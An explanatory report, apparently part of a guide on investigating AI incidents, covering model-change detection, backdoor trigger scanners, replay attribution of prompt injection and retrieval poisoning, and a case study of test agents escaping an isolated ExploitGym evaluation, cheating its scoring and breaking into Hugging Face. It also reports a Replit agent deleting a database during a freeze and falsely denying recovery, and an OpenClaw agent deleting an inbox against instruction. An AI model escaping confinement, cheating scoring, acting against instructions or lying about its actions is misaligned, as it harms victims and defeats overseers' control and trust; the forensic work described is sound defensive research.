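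| API-TAIL | *API-TAIL*, 2026 | 200 replies and the advertised weights | At least 69% power in 13 of 16 settings | Under $0.16 per audit, plus a few minutes of GPU time |

AUC is the chance that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUC isn't comparable with power. On the benchmark used for log-probability tracking, Model Equality Testing had an AUC of 0.670, and hourly tests would have cost $146 a year. The benchmark consists mostly of very small changes, and the same researchers designed both it and log-probability tracking, but the gap between the two methods is large.

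API-TAIL's figures are for a provider that diverts 10 per cent of requests. The results varied a lot with the substitute model. Under ordinary user settings, the method had no power against an older Qwen model from the developer's own platform, even with 400 requests, but it detected the same model from another provider 69 per cent of the time with 200 requests. The company evaluated its own method, and nobody else seems to have repeated the tests yet.

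The hourly methods are most useful to an investigator for dating a change. If the signal shifts between 14:00 and 15:00 on 13 September, the investigator can ask the provider what it did in that hour. API-TAIL works on text alone, so an investigator could in principle apply it to replies stored on the day of the incident, although the published tests used only replies collected for the study.

### False alarms and harmless drift

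When nothing has changed, a test at the 5 per cent level gives a false alarm one time in 20. If the company compares 20 unrelated measures, such as reply length, refusal rate and the number of tool calls, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If an investigator reports only the measure that appeared to change, the result is weak evidence that the model's behaviour has changed.

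A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests, so each of the 20 measures needs a p-value below 0.0025. Gao and colleagues used this correction to combine their results from three sets of prompts. The correction makes real changes harder to detect, so with 20 measures the company would need about 1,100 responses per period, instead of 590, to detect the rise from 2 to 5 per cent. Choosing one main measure before looking at the later data, and treating the others as leads, requires fewer responses.

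Frequent monitoring causes the same problem, because hourly tests at the 5 per cent level would produce around 440 false alarms a year per endpoint. Chauvin and colleagues therefore raised an alarm only when the signal was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Over more than four months, they still found 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints. No provider confirmed any of these changes. Two didn't reply, and two others declined to give details, though one of them said it makes changes regularly. B3IT found eight lasting changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days, one of which matched Together AI's public notice that it had redirected users of one Mistral model to a newer one.

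Most differences from a baseline are probably innocent, because providers update models, move them to new hardware and adjust their default settings. *KBF* (2026), which describes another method for auditing resellers, notes that a false alarm can implicate an honest reseller. To limit false alarms, *API-TAIL* sets its threshold using 16 to 19 legitimate configurations of the advertised model. Its false-alarm rate on 26 honest endpoints was at most 6.9 per cent. When the researchers set thresholds for Model Equality Testing and the rank-based uniformity test in the same way, neither could detect a 10 per cent substitution with 200 requests. A test can look powerful only because its designers compared the suspect endpoint with a single reference configuration.

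Changes on the customer's side can be just as misleading, particularly when an investigator uses logs of real work instead of a fixed test set. Suppose the assistant mishandles 1 per cent of domestic invoices and 10 per cent of foreign ones. If foreign invoices rise from 10 to 40 per cent of the total, the overall error rate rises from 1.9 to 4.6 per cent, although the assistant has not changed. Comparing each type of invoice separately with its own baseline would reveal this. CoSAI includes drift measurements in its recommended log fields and acknowledges that a large drift may mean poisoning or just a change in the system's environment.

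A new system prompt can also change the results. The company should run the fixed inputs on the current model with both the old and new prompts. If the bad replies appear only with the new prompt, the model probably hasn't changed. A statistically significant difference shows only that the replies changed, not that they got worse or that somebody attacked the system.

### Repeating a standard attack test

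Many companies test their AI systems with a fixed set of attacks, such as invoices with hidden instructions or requests meant to get around the model's rules. The stored results can serve as a scan baseline. CoSAI recommends red-team exercises, attempts to reproduce the attack and robustness tests before a repaired system goes back into service. The results of these tests are much easier to interpret if the company can compare them with results from before the incident.

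Suppose 15 of 500 test attacks worked in June and 40 of the same 500 worked in October. The success rate rose by 5 percentage points, from 3 to 8 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the rise is about 2 to 8 points, so the assistant has almost certainly become easier to manipulate.

This comparison is fair only if the test stays the same. If a newer release of the scanning program contains 600 attacks, the investigator should compare only the 500 that are in both releases. Some programs generate new attacks during the test based on the model's replies. These programs can find more weaknesses, but they make a poor baseline unless the company saves the attacks and reruns them word for word.

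The grading can change too. If a language model classifies each attack as a success or failure, the investigator should run the same version of it on the raw replies from both dates, as with any classifier, and have a person check a sample of its results.

The list of attacks whose result changed is often more informative than the total. If most of them involve hidden text in PDF files, for instance, the company should look at the software that extracts text from PDFs. Each of these attacks needs several runs at both dates, because an attack that works 30 per cent of the time will usually fail in a single run.

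A system can score better than its earlier baseline without being safer. Well-known attack collections are public, so a developer may have trained the model on them, or the provider may have added a filter that recognises their wording. A private set of attacks reduces this problem.

### Why random tests miss backdoors

Suppose the investigator runs 3,000 randomly chosen invoices through the model and sees no bad responses. As with a clean sample of log records, the upper limit on the rate of bad responses at 95 per cent confidence is roughly three divided by the sample size, which here is 0.1 per cent. This result is useful for ordinary faults, but it applies only to invoices chosen in the same way.

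Suppose someone planted a backdoor triggered by a supplier number that appears on one invoice in a million. A test on 3,000 random invoices would have about a 99.7 per cent chance of missing the backdoor. The bound of 0.1 per cent would still be correct, since the rate on ordinary invoices is one in a million. But the attacker can put the number on an invoice whenever they choose.

More random testing helps very little. The investigator would need to test about three million invoices to have a 95 per cent chance of including that supplier number. A trigger that never occurs in normal business, such as a string of nonsense characters, would not turn up. Comparing the model with its baseline has the same weakness.

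### Searching for the trigger

An investigator who has the weights can look for the trigger directly. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner, from 2026, relies on the fact that models tend to memorise some of their training data. It gets the suspect model to generate text without a prompt, which may reproduce pieces of the poisoned examples. It then looks for recurring strings and ranks them by their effect on the model's outputs and on its attention, the internal mechanism that determines which earlier words influence the next one. The investigator doesn't need to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour in advance.

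*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the scanner's results. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88 per cent) with a backdoor that always produces the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In a harder test on six models trained to write insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger for most of them. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

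The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tests the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20 per cent. The detection rate is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 74 to 95 per cent, and it applies only to the kinds of backdoor the researchers planted. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context, and that it doesn't examine an agent's memory or harness.

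An outside test supports that concern. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger was a style of writing rather than a fixed string that a scanner could find. The model's hidden behaviour was activated by text that expresses obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. The researchers let the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was a plain question about the title of a Harry Potter book, which would not have activated the hidden behaviour. This tested only the first step of Microsoft's method, on one model, but the later steps can't rank a trigger that the first step doesn't produce.

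Other scanners have raised false alarms. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that an early version of its scanner reacted to a harmless tutorial on base64, a common way of encoding data as text, and to odd strings from clean copies of GPT-2 and Llama. The scanner's first test panel had only eight models, three of them with backdoors. The researchers changed the scanner's rules to remove these alarms but acknowledge that fixing one cause of false alarms doesn't guarantee it still detects unknown backdoors.

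A search for a backdoor's trigger may find a phrase that works but is not the one the attacker chose. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also produced harmful replies in the models it examined. These additional triggers make a backdoor easier to find. The investigator's report should call a recovered phrase "a phrase that activates the behaviour".

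Once a trigger is known, the model's internal activity can help investigators recognise it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Certain patterns of internal activity separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly. But some of these patterns detected the trigger without controlling the change of language, so investigators can't assume that switching off a pattern will remove the backdoor.

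Linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, may detect a backdoor even when its trigger is unknown. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which probes detected, with an AUC above 0.99, when a model was about to switch to its hidden behaviour. Some of those probes were trained only on general examples without the trigger. The researchers had planted these backdoors themselves, so a real attacker's backdoor could be harder to detect.

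An investigator has one advantage over someone vetting a newly downloaded model, because if a backdoor caused the incident, the system must have received the trigger, which may still be in the stored prompts and documents. Running a probe over every input from the week of the incident is therefore a much better use of time than testing another 3,000 random invoices.

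## Finding what caused the harmful behaviour

A checksum mismatch or a departure from the baseline shows that something changed, but not that the change caused the wrong payment. To find the cause, an investigator lists the possible explanations, works out what evidence each would have left, and looks for evidence that would distinguish between them. AI Investigations, an open guide for practitioners, warns that investigators rarely know at the start whether an agent acted on its own, served as someone's tool or came under attack. An investigator who opens the case as a "prompt injection" may collect only evidence that fits that explanation.

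### Five explanations and what each predicts

| Explanation | Agent audit log | Classifier log | Checksums | Behavioural baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected text in a new document | The harmful call comes soon after the model receives the text | Perhaps a prompt-attack flag, if the classifier screened the document | Match | No change on the old test inputs |
| Poisoned stored document or memory | The same text enters the context in several sessions | Flags may begin on the day someone stored the text | Weights match; the index or memory differs from an older copy | The whole assistant may change, but the bare model does not |
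| Altered or backdoored model | A harmful call that nothing in the context asks for, perhaps after a trigger | Perhaps more flagged outputs, with no flagged input | Mismatch if someone changed the files after the company hashed them | May change, unless the tests lack the trigger |
| Stolen credentials | No record of the action, or a tool call that no model reply requested | No event for the action | Match, unless the intruder also changed files | No change |
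| Misbehaviour with no attacker | An ambiguous instruction, an honest but wrong document, or a misreading | Usually nothing | Match | The same error at a low rate before the incident, or a rise after an ordinary update |

Matching checksums are compatible with every explanation, so they do little to distinguish between them. A tool call that no model reply requested is much more informative, since it points to stolen credentials or a fault in the harness.

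In the invoice case, the account change and the payment need separate explanations. The agent audit log contains the model's reply requesting the change, and the invoice's notes field contains the new account number. An intruder with a stolen login could have changed the account directly, but would also have had to forge that reply. A poisoned memory remains possible until someone searches the assistant's notes for the account number.

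An altered model is harder to rule out, because the alteration and the invoice could have caused the behaviour together. For example, an edited chat template could have made the assistant follow instructions in the invoice without changing what appeared in the log. Running the invoice through a trusted copy of the system would test this.

The supplier may also really have changed banks. An employee can check by calling the supplier on a number from an old contract, not the invoice. Harmful outputs often have innocent sources. For example, *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google's AI search summaries once suggested putting glue in pizza sauce because the model had received a Reddit joke as context.

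Evidence that the invoice caused the account change doesn't explain the payment at 10:42:51, which is missing from the agent log. A scheduled payment program may have paid the account now on file, or someone may have used a stolen login.

### Replaying the recorded context

The most direct test of a suspected cause is to rebuild the context, run the model on it many times, change one element and compare how often the harmful action occurs. *AgentSentry* (2026), which describes a defence against prompt injection, gives a useful way to divide the context for such a test. It takes a snapshot at the moment a tool returns its result and before the agent acts on it:

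c = h ⊕ x ⊕ r

Here x is the user's part of the context, r is the text from tools, retrieval or memory, h is everything else that the test holds fixed, and ⊕ means combining the parts into the model's input. AgentSentry uses re-runs from this point to decide whether a pending action still follows from the user's task. An investigator can do the same after the harm has occurred:

1. Rebuild the context up to the last tool result before the harmful call. For the invoice, this is the text that `call_87` returned.
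2. Use the same model version, system prompt, tool list and sampling settings.
3. Replace the real tools with dummies that return recorded results, so that no test run can move money.
4. Define the harmful action before the first run, for example as a request to change the supplier's account without asking anyone.
5. Run the original and the changed context at least 50 times each. Alternate between them, because a model's answers can vary with the load on the server.

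Suppose the assistant requests the account change in 34 of 50 runs with the invoice (68 per cent) and in 1 of 50 without it (2 per cent). The difference is 66 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 50 to 77. If the invoice made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a billion such tests.

The rates also give a rough answer to whether the invoice caused the change on the day:

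(0.68 − 0.02) / 0.68 ≈ 0.97

About 97 per cent of the harmful runs with the invoice would not have been harmful without it. Because there were only 50 runs with the invoice and 50 without, the true figure could be as low as about 80 per cent. This estimate applies to the real incident only if the rebuilt context matches the original.

This comparison does not show which part of the invoice mattered. Without an invoice, the assistant has little reason to change any supplier's account, so the rate would have fallen even if the notes field were harmless. A fairer test keeps the invoice and replaces the suspicious sentence with an ordinary one of similar length. If the harmful action then occurs in 2 of 50 runs, the suspicious sentence is responsible for most of the effect. The test can't identify who wrote that sentence, or whether that person knew an AI system would read it.

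The one harmful run without the invoice may mean that the assistant sometimes changes bank details with no prompting, which would be a fault in the system even if this incident was an attack.

### When two texts are involved

Removing one element at a time can miss the cause. Suppose the assistant's memory also contained a note about the new account. The table gives the number of harmful runs out of 50 in two imaginary investigations.

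| Texts in the context | Either text is enough | Both texts are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice and memory note | 34 | 34 |
| Invoice only | 33 | 1 |
| Memory note only | 35 | 2 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

If either text alone can cause the harmful behaviour, removing the invoice hardly changes the rate, and an investigator who stopped there would wrongly rule it out as a cause. If the behaviour requires both texts, an investigator who tested each one alone would wrongly rule out both. The investigator can tell these cases apart only by testing all four combinations (both texts, each one alone, and neither).

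The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, combines such results into one score per text. It adds the texts one at a time, records how much each raises the rate of the harmful action, and averages over every possible order. If either text is enough, the invoice scores

½[(0.66 − 0.02) + (0.68 − 0.70)] = 0.31

and the memory note scores 0.35. If both are needed, the scores are 0.32 and 0.34. The method therefore finds both texts in both investigations, but the scores alone don't show whether one text would have been enough.

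With 200 passages there are far too many combinations to test, which is why researchers have developed faster methods.

### If the model version has been retired

After a provider retires a model version, the investigator can run the same test only on the nearest available one. If the newer model doesn't follow the malicious sentence in any of 50 runs, its developers may have made it more resistant than the retired version. If it follows the sentence in 34 runs, the test shows that the sentence can steer a related model, which supports the injection explanation but doesn't prove it.

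Raw replies saved for the behavioural baseline may be better evidence. If the company's June tests included invoices with hidden instructions, the replies show how often the retired version followed those instructions. The investigator can also use a different model to trace the recorded reply to passages in the recorded context.

### Tracing a reply to text in the context

TracLLM speeds up the search by testing passages in groups. An investigator who wants the five most influential of 200 passages would start with eight groups of 25. The program:

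1. scores each group by how much it raises the probability that the model gives the recorded reply;
2. keeps the five groups with the highest scores;
3. splits each remaining group in half and repeats the process until every group is a single passage.

It scores each passage with three methods, including an estimate of the Shapley value, and keeps the highest score. For the Shapley estimate, it averages only the largest 20 per cent of the increases, because a passage that works only in combination with others has no effect in many of the orders in which passages can be added.

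Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM on documents averaging 10,000 to 18,000 words. They inserted an instruction to give a wrong answer at five random places in each document, then divided the document into 100-word passages. On MuSiQue, a set of question-answering documents, 94 per cent of the passages TracLLM reported were malicious (its precision), and it found 77 per cent of all the malicious passages (its recall). An inserted instruction can straddle two passages, so a document may contain more malicious passages than a program that reports only five can find.

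Each search took nearly seven minutes on powerful graphics processors, which is acceptable for one invoice but slow for thousands of replies. Removing one passage at a time found only 13 per cent of the malicious passages, because the remaining copies of the instruction still worked.

In another test, the researchers inserted three instructions and then removed the five passages that TracLLM reported. The attack's success rate fell from 77 to 3 per cent. This removal test, like the one with the invoice, is stronger evidence than a high score. An investigator who doesn't know how many malicious passages there are can remove the five that TracLLM reports, check whether the harmful reply persists and, if it does, run TracLLM again. With ten inserted instructions, this took about two rounds on average.

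AttnTrace, a later program by several of the same researchers, uses the model's attention weights, which measure how strongly each token in the context feeds into each token in the reply. Averaging the weights over a whole passage works poorly because most of the attention goes to a few tokens, such as full stops, so AttnTrace averages only the five tokens in each passage that receive the most attention. Attention also divides among passages that lead to the same reply, so AttnTrace repeats the calculation on 30 random selections of 40 per cent of the passages and averages the results.

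Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) reported in *AttnTrace* that their method achieved 99 per cent precision and 81 per cent recall on the same MuSiQue test, taking about 22 seconds. They also ran it on an 18,350-word research paper containing a hidden instruction to AI reviewers to recommend acceptance. The method ranked the passage with the instruction first, after 36 seconds.

Customers can't read the attention weights of a rented model, so the researchers gave the context and the reply to a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. For replies that GPT-5 had written, this stand-in found 92 per cent of the malicious passages. The method could help when the original model has been retired, as long as the company kept the context and the reply. But it identifies the passages that best account for the reply in Llama, not in the original model, so a report should name the stand-in.

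Both programs always produce a list, even when there was no attack. Five high-scoring passages are therefore only leads, and the investigator still has to read them and test them by replay. A prompt-injection detector can help with the reading. When one called DataSentinel was given full-length documents, it flagged every clean one. When it was given only the top three passages from AttnTrace, it flagged 6 per cent of clean documents and missed up to 21 per cent of attacks, depending on the type of attack.

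An agent's log mixes the user's legitimate tool calls with those an attacker induced, and passage scores don't separate the two. *AgentTracer* (2026) describes a program of the same name that starts from the suspicious call, picks out the calls that depart from the user's task, and traces those back to where the injected text entered.

### Can an attacker hide from these methods?

Wang and colleagues proved that the Shapley version of TracLLM finds every responsible passage if the reply needs all of them, or if any one of them is enough to produce it. The user must also ask for at least as many passages as are responsible. The proof assumes that the model either always or never gives the reply for a given set of passages. Real models fall in between, so the proof is some reassurance but doesn't guarantee that the method will find every responsible passage in practice.

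Wang and colleagues tried to defeat AttnTrace with malicious text optimised to control the reply while attracting little attention. AttnTrace still ranked the malicious text first in every successful attack. The test used 50 questions, and each context had only ten clean documents and one malicious one.

Splitting the instruction made the attack harder to trace. In this test, four separate fragments told the model to join two strings and obey the result. AttnTrace found 77 to 87 per cent of the fragments when it reported five passages, depending on the documents. Reporting ten raised this to between 88 and 98 per cent, but more than half of those passages were not part of the attack. The attack worked on current models only after the researchers removed the user's own instruction.

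### Finding poisoned documents in a retrieval store

The customer-service chatbot that asked people for card details had a planted document in its index. An investigator may know of only one bad reply and need to find every document that could cause one like it, including some that weren't in the context that day.

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGForensics, a program for this. It takes the customer's question and the bad reply, and retrieves the five most relevant texts from the store. A language model then judges whether each text is written to induce that reply, regardless of what is true. The program removes the texts it judges to be poisoned and retrieves again until it has found five harmless ones.

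The researchers attacked three question-answering systems in three ways, usually with five poisoned texts per question, and collected 50 wrong answers for each combination. RAGForensics classified 97.4 to 99.6 per cent of texts correctly. It missed at most 3.2 per cent of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged at most 2.7 per cent of the others.

They then tried to deceive the judging model, either by adding a claim that the text would lead to the correct answer or by putting the correct answer inside the poisoned text. Accuracy stayed above 96 per cent, and the program missed at most 4.7 per cent of the poisoned texts. The program is not designed for attacks that aim to produce random wrong answers, because no particular reply links the documents in those attacks.

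Split instructions are a more serious weakness. The table gives results that Wang and colleagues, who developed AttnTrace, obtained on the MuSiQue documents. It includes RAGOrigin, a second retrieval-store method, introduced in *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025).

| Method | Precision, ordinary injection | Recall, ordinary injection | Seconds per reply | Precision, split instruction | Recall, split instruction |
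|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 | No result | No result |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.81 | 22 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| RAGForensics | 0.53 | 0.42 | 372 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| RAGOrigin | 0.99 | 0.81 | 9 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

RAGForensics and RAGOrigin assess each text separately, so a fragment that does nothing by itself looks harmless. RAGForensics was also designed for texts from a retrieval store, whereas these were passages of long documents. On retrieved texts with false facts, it matched or beat AttnTrace but took about 170 seconds, compared with 6 to 9 for AttnTrace. For ordinary poisoning of a retrieval store, RAGOrigin was as accurate as any of the methods and took about four seconds.

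None of these programs can identify an attacker. A text that leads the model to a wrong answer may be a forgery or an out-of-date contract, and RAGForensics is designed not to distinguish between the two. The document's upload record is much better evidence of who added it and when.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a test for errors that no attack caused. They remove the flagged texts and ask the question again, and if the wrong answer persists, they conclude that it came from the model. A single repetition does not establish this, because the program may have missed a poisoned text or the model may answer differently next time. Repeated runs would make the test much more convincing.

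### Tracing behaviour to training data

If the evidence points to a poisoned model, investigators need to find which training examples were responsible. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) presents an early method for neural networks in general. According to Zhang and colleagues, the method starts from a known misclassification, then repeatedly clusters the training examples and discards the clean ones until a poisoned set remains. It requires the model's gradients or parameters, so a customer renting a model can't use it.

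Zhang's team adapted the idea to retrieval stores by having a language model sort the retrieved texts into two clusters. It classified 98 to 100 per cent of texts correctly when they contained direct instructions, but only 67 to 83 per cent when they contained false facts. These figures don't measure how well the original method works on training data.

*Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) presents CodeTracer, a method for models that complete programmers' code. It takes an unsafe completion and derives a "fingerprint" of the flaw. A separate language model then compares the fingerprint with candidate examples from the fine-tuning data to check whether each contains the same insecure logic, even if the code looks different. The method doesn't need gradients.

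Finding a similar training example is weaker evidence than a removal test. Ordinary programmers write insecure code too, so the example may be an honest mistake that had no effect on the model. A removal test would mean retraining the model without the suspect examples and measuring the unsafe completions again. This is affordable for a small fine-tuned model but usually too expensive for a large one. The company must also have kept the training data.

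### The model's own explanation

An investigator may have two kinds of text in which the model explains its actions, the reasoning it generated before acting and the answers it gave when asked afterwards. AI Investigations describes a model's answers about itself as "artifacts, not testimony". They record what the model generated and need checking like any other record.

One of the site's case files shows the reason for this caution. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during an explicit freeze on changes. The agent had also fabricated records, and it falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. Anyone who believed that claim would have given up on recovering the data.

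Zhang and colleagues told the model in a retrieval system to explain which texts it had used for its answer. The explanations omitted 17 to 33 per cent of the poisoned texts that contained false facts, but almost none of those that contained direct instructions. Several poisoned texts usually supported the same answer, so some of the omitted texts may have had no influence, and the true rate of omission could be lower.

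An attacker can make a model miss many more of the poisoned texts that led to an answer. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to cite the passages that supported a given answer, and it found 78 to 88 per cent of the poisoned texts. When they added "Do not cite this passage" to each poisoned text, it found only 37 to 55 per cent.

The citations an agent records for a harmful action can also omit the document containing the attack text. In 54 runs with attack texts, Yun and colleagues counted four incidents that met their criteria. In all four, the agent's list of inputs for the first harmful action left out that document, although two of the agents had cited it earlier. The four cases come from one model and one task, so they can't establish a general rate.

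These measurements cover explanations and citations, not long reasoning text. When researchers tested reasoning text by planting a hint in a question, models often used the hint without mentioning it. An investigator therefore shouldn't rule out an invoice as the cause just because the reasoning text doesn't mention its notes field.

An explanation is more useful for the texts it names than for those it omits. In the test on one dataset, HotpotQA, the explanations named 77.5 per cent of the poisoned texts and 2.6 per cent of the harmless ones, so a poisoned text was about 30 times as likely to be named. If a text was not named, the odds that it was poisoned fell only to about a quarter of their previous value. The ratios would be different in a real incident, but they are a good reason to read explanations and reasoning text for leads.

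Reasoning text written before the action is also useful because later questions can't have influenced it. If the assistant wrote at 10:42:03 that the invoice asked it to update the bank details first, the investigator can check whether the invoice contains that request and, if it does, replay the context without it. If the assistant instead cited a supplier email that isn't in the mailbox, the investigator should look for it in the rest of the context before concluding that the model invented it.

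Some providers return only a summary of the model's reasoning. The summary is generated separately and may leave out a crucial detail, so the case file should label it as a summary.

### When the correct finding is "undetermined"

An investigator should leave the cause undetermined when two or more explanations fit the evidence about equally well and no available test can tell them apart. This often happens when nobody stored the context, when a replay doesn't reproduce the action, or when the only surviving account comes from the model or from someone with a stake in the outcome.

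Only one incident in Yun and colleagues' simulated bank qualified for their removal experiment. They replayed it twice with the suspect input and twice without, and the harmful action never occurred. Two runs with no harmful action are compatible with a true rate as high as 78 per cent, so the experiment could not show whether the input caused the action. Fifty such runs would have lowered that limit to about 6 per cent.

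Even good records may not settle whether there was an incident. The same researchers applied fixed rules on what the agent was authorised to do, but could not resolve 277 of 694 completed runs (40 per cent). They had set up the environment themselves and kept the logs, advantages that most companies will not have.

An untested explanation can be mistaken for a finding. In February 2026, the personal assistant OpenClaw deleted much of a Meta employee's inbox despite an instruction not to act. The usual explanation is that the software had shortened its context and lost the instruction. According to AI Investigations, this account is the operator's own reconstruction, and nobody else has examined it. The hypothesis is reasonable, and a replay with and without the instruction could test it if the original context still exists.

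In the other case, an OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a maintainer of the Matplotlib software project after he rejected its code. Nobody has reliably identified who deployed the agent, and people still dispute how far it acted on its own. The public posts could have been the same whether a person directed the agent or it acted alone, so studying them further is unlikely to settle the question, but the deployer's logs might.

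When the cause is undetermined, the report should list the explanations the evidence has excluded, those that remain, and the record that could decide between the remaining ones. For the payment at 10:42:51, that record is the payment system's connection log. If the log shows a connection from the company's scheduled payment program, the changed account number explains the payment without a stolen login. If it shows a connection from an unfamiliar machine, stolen credentials become the leading explanation for the payment, even though the replay still points to the invoice as the cause of the account change. If the log no longer exists, the cause of the payment stays undetermined.

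## The investigation of the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Both companies and an outside team investigated the intrusion and published their findings. Hugging Face's technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), came out on 27 July, and OpenAI's technical report followed in August. The outside team, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

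OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well agents find and exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone in an isolated environment, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Some agents were mistakenly given impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat the automatic scoring. They reached the internet and took over a code sandbox, a machine for running untrusted code, that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open. From there they entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

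### The victim's evidence

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts and noticed the intrusion because several signals fitted together. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company as saying that its responders had to connect thousands of faint signals from several systems, and that the path that worked was hidden among thousands of failed attempts.

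Some of the evidence was conventional logs from Hugging Face's dataset-processing machines, its API and the affected pod (a group of software containers that run together). The rest came from the agents' own logs. Responders retrieved some of these from the outside code sandbox while stopping the intrusion, much as investigators of an ordinary break-in would retrieve logs from an attacker's seized server.

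*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length the timeline's summary, which covers about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. Hugging Face traced the log entries to shell commands and to answers the agents submitted to the evaluation, then matched the actions with its own platform logs. The agents' logs recorded the commands they sent, and the platform logs recorded the effects.

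The count of 17,613 actions includes only those that Hugging Face recovered, so it omits anything the agents did that left no log in the company's hands. It also includes actions from before the break-in. According to the daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 4,914 of the actions (28 per cent) date from 9 and 10 July, when the agents had not yet entered Hugging Face's production systems. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that the company later corrected its wording on this point. The recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the agents spent about two and a half of those inside the company's infrastructure.

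### Decoding the agents' logs with another model

The agents had encrypted much of what they sent and split it into pieces. Reading it by hand would have taken too long, so Hugging Face tried using AI. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), the company first sent the material to leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Punto Informatico's *Hugging Face* names the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

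Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines, which also kept the attack data, including the stolen credentials, inside the company. Analysis agents based on the model went through more than 17,000 recorded events. They rebuilt the timeline, extracted indicators of compromise, listed the credentials the intruders had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days, and advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need it.

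Some results of this analysis are more reliable than others. Decryption is fairly easy to check, since an ordinary program can repeat it with the same key and should get the same text, but there is no such test for a model's judgement that an action was a decoy. The disclosure gives no error rate for either step. The model deciphered most of the encrypted material, but nobody at Hugging Face had read the rest when the timeline came out.

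On 16 July, Hugging Face had the agents' logs but still did not know which model had attacked it. The commands suggested a harness built for security research, but they could not identify the model because they would have looked the same whichever model wrote them.

### A third party's copies

HiddenLayer, a security company, had independent evidence of part of the attack. The agents had stored files in public repositories on Hugging Face, and HiddenLayer's automatic monitoring found two of these repositories. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* contains the company's analysis. HiddenLayer listed 544 objects and retrieved 510, including the agents' tools, the output of their commands and stolen files.

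The upload times run from 17:01:52 UTC on 11 July to 01:38:36 on 12 July, covering less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours. HiddenLayer could partly reconstruct the operation command by command within that window. The upload times also fit the other evidence. Wijk and colleagues place the first execution of the agents' code on Hugging Face's servers in the afternoon of 11 July, and OpenAI dates the first reports back from additional compromised workers to that evening.

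HiddenLayer has a commercial interest in publicising attacks like this one, but its files do not depend on what OpenAI or Hugging Face chose to log.

### The operator's evidence

OpenAI saw signs of trouble well before Hugging Face did. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised on Artifactory, the server from which they installed software packages. The team also saw instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI traced some Hugging Face activity to that period. It found no evidence that this activity was connected with the July intrusion, but the behaviour was similar.

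| Date | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported a port sweep, a search for reachable services, inside the research network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed a failure of Artifactory late on 4 July; responders found an unauthorised user, added programs and changed settings | OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials |
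| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced an intrusion the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool reported unusual identity-related calls by Artifactory's accounts | OpenAI investigated and stopped the active ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face |

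The last step identified the attacker. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to its own incident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) singles out this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible.

OpenAI treated the matching credentials as a possible link. They were not conclusive on their own, because two attackers can steal the same password. Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had also found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account. Three shared identifiers of different kinds are unlikely to be a coincidence. All three are ordinary indicators of compromise, so the two companies could compare them without analysing how the agents reasoned.

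### Why nobody connected the signals earlier

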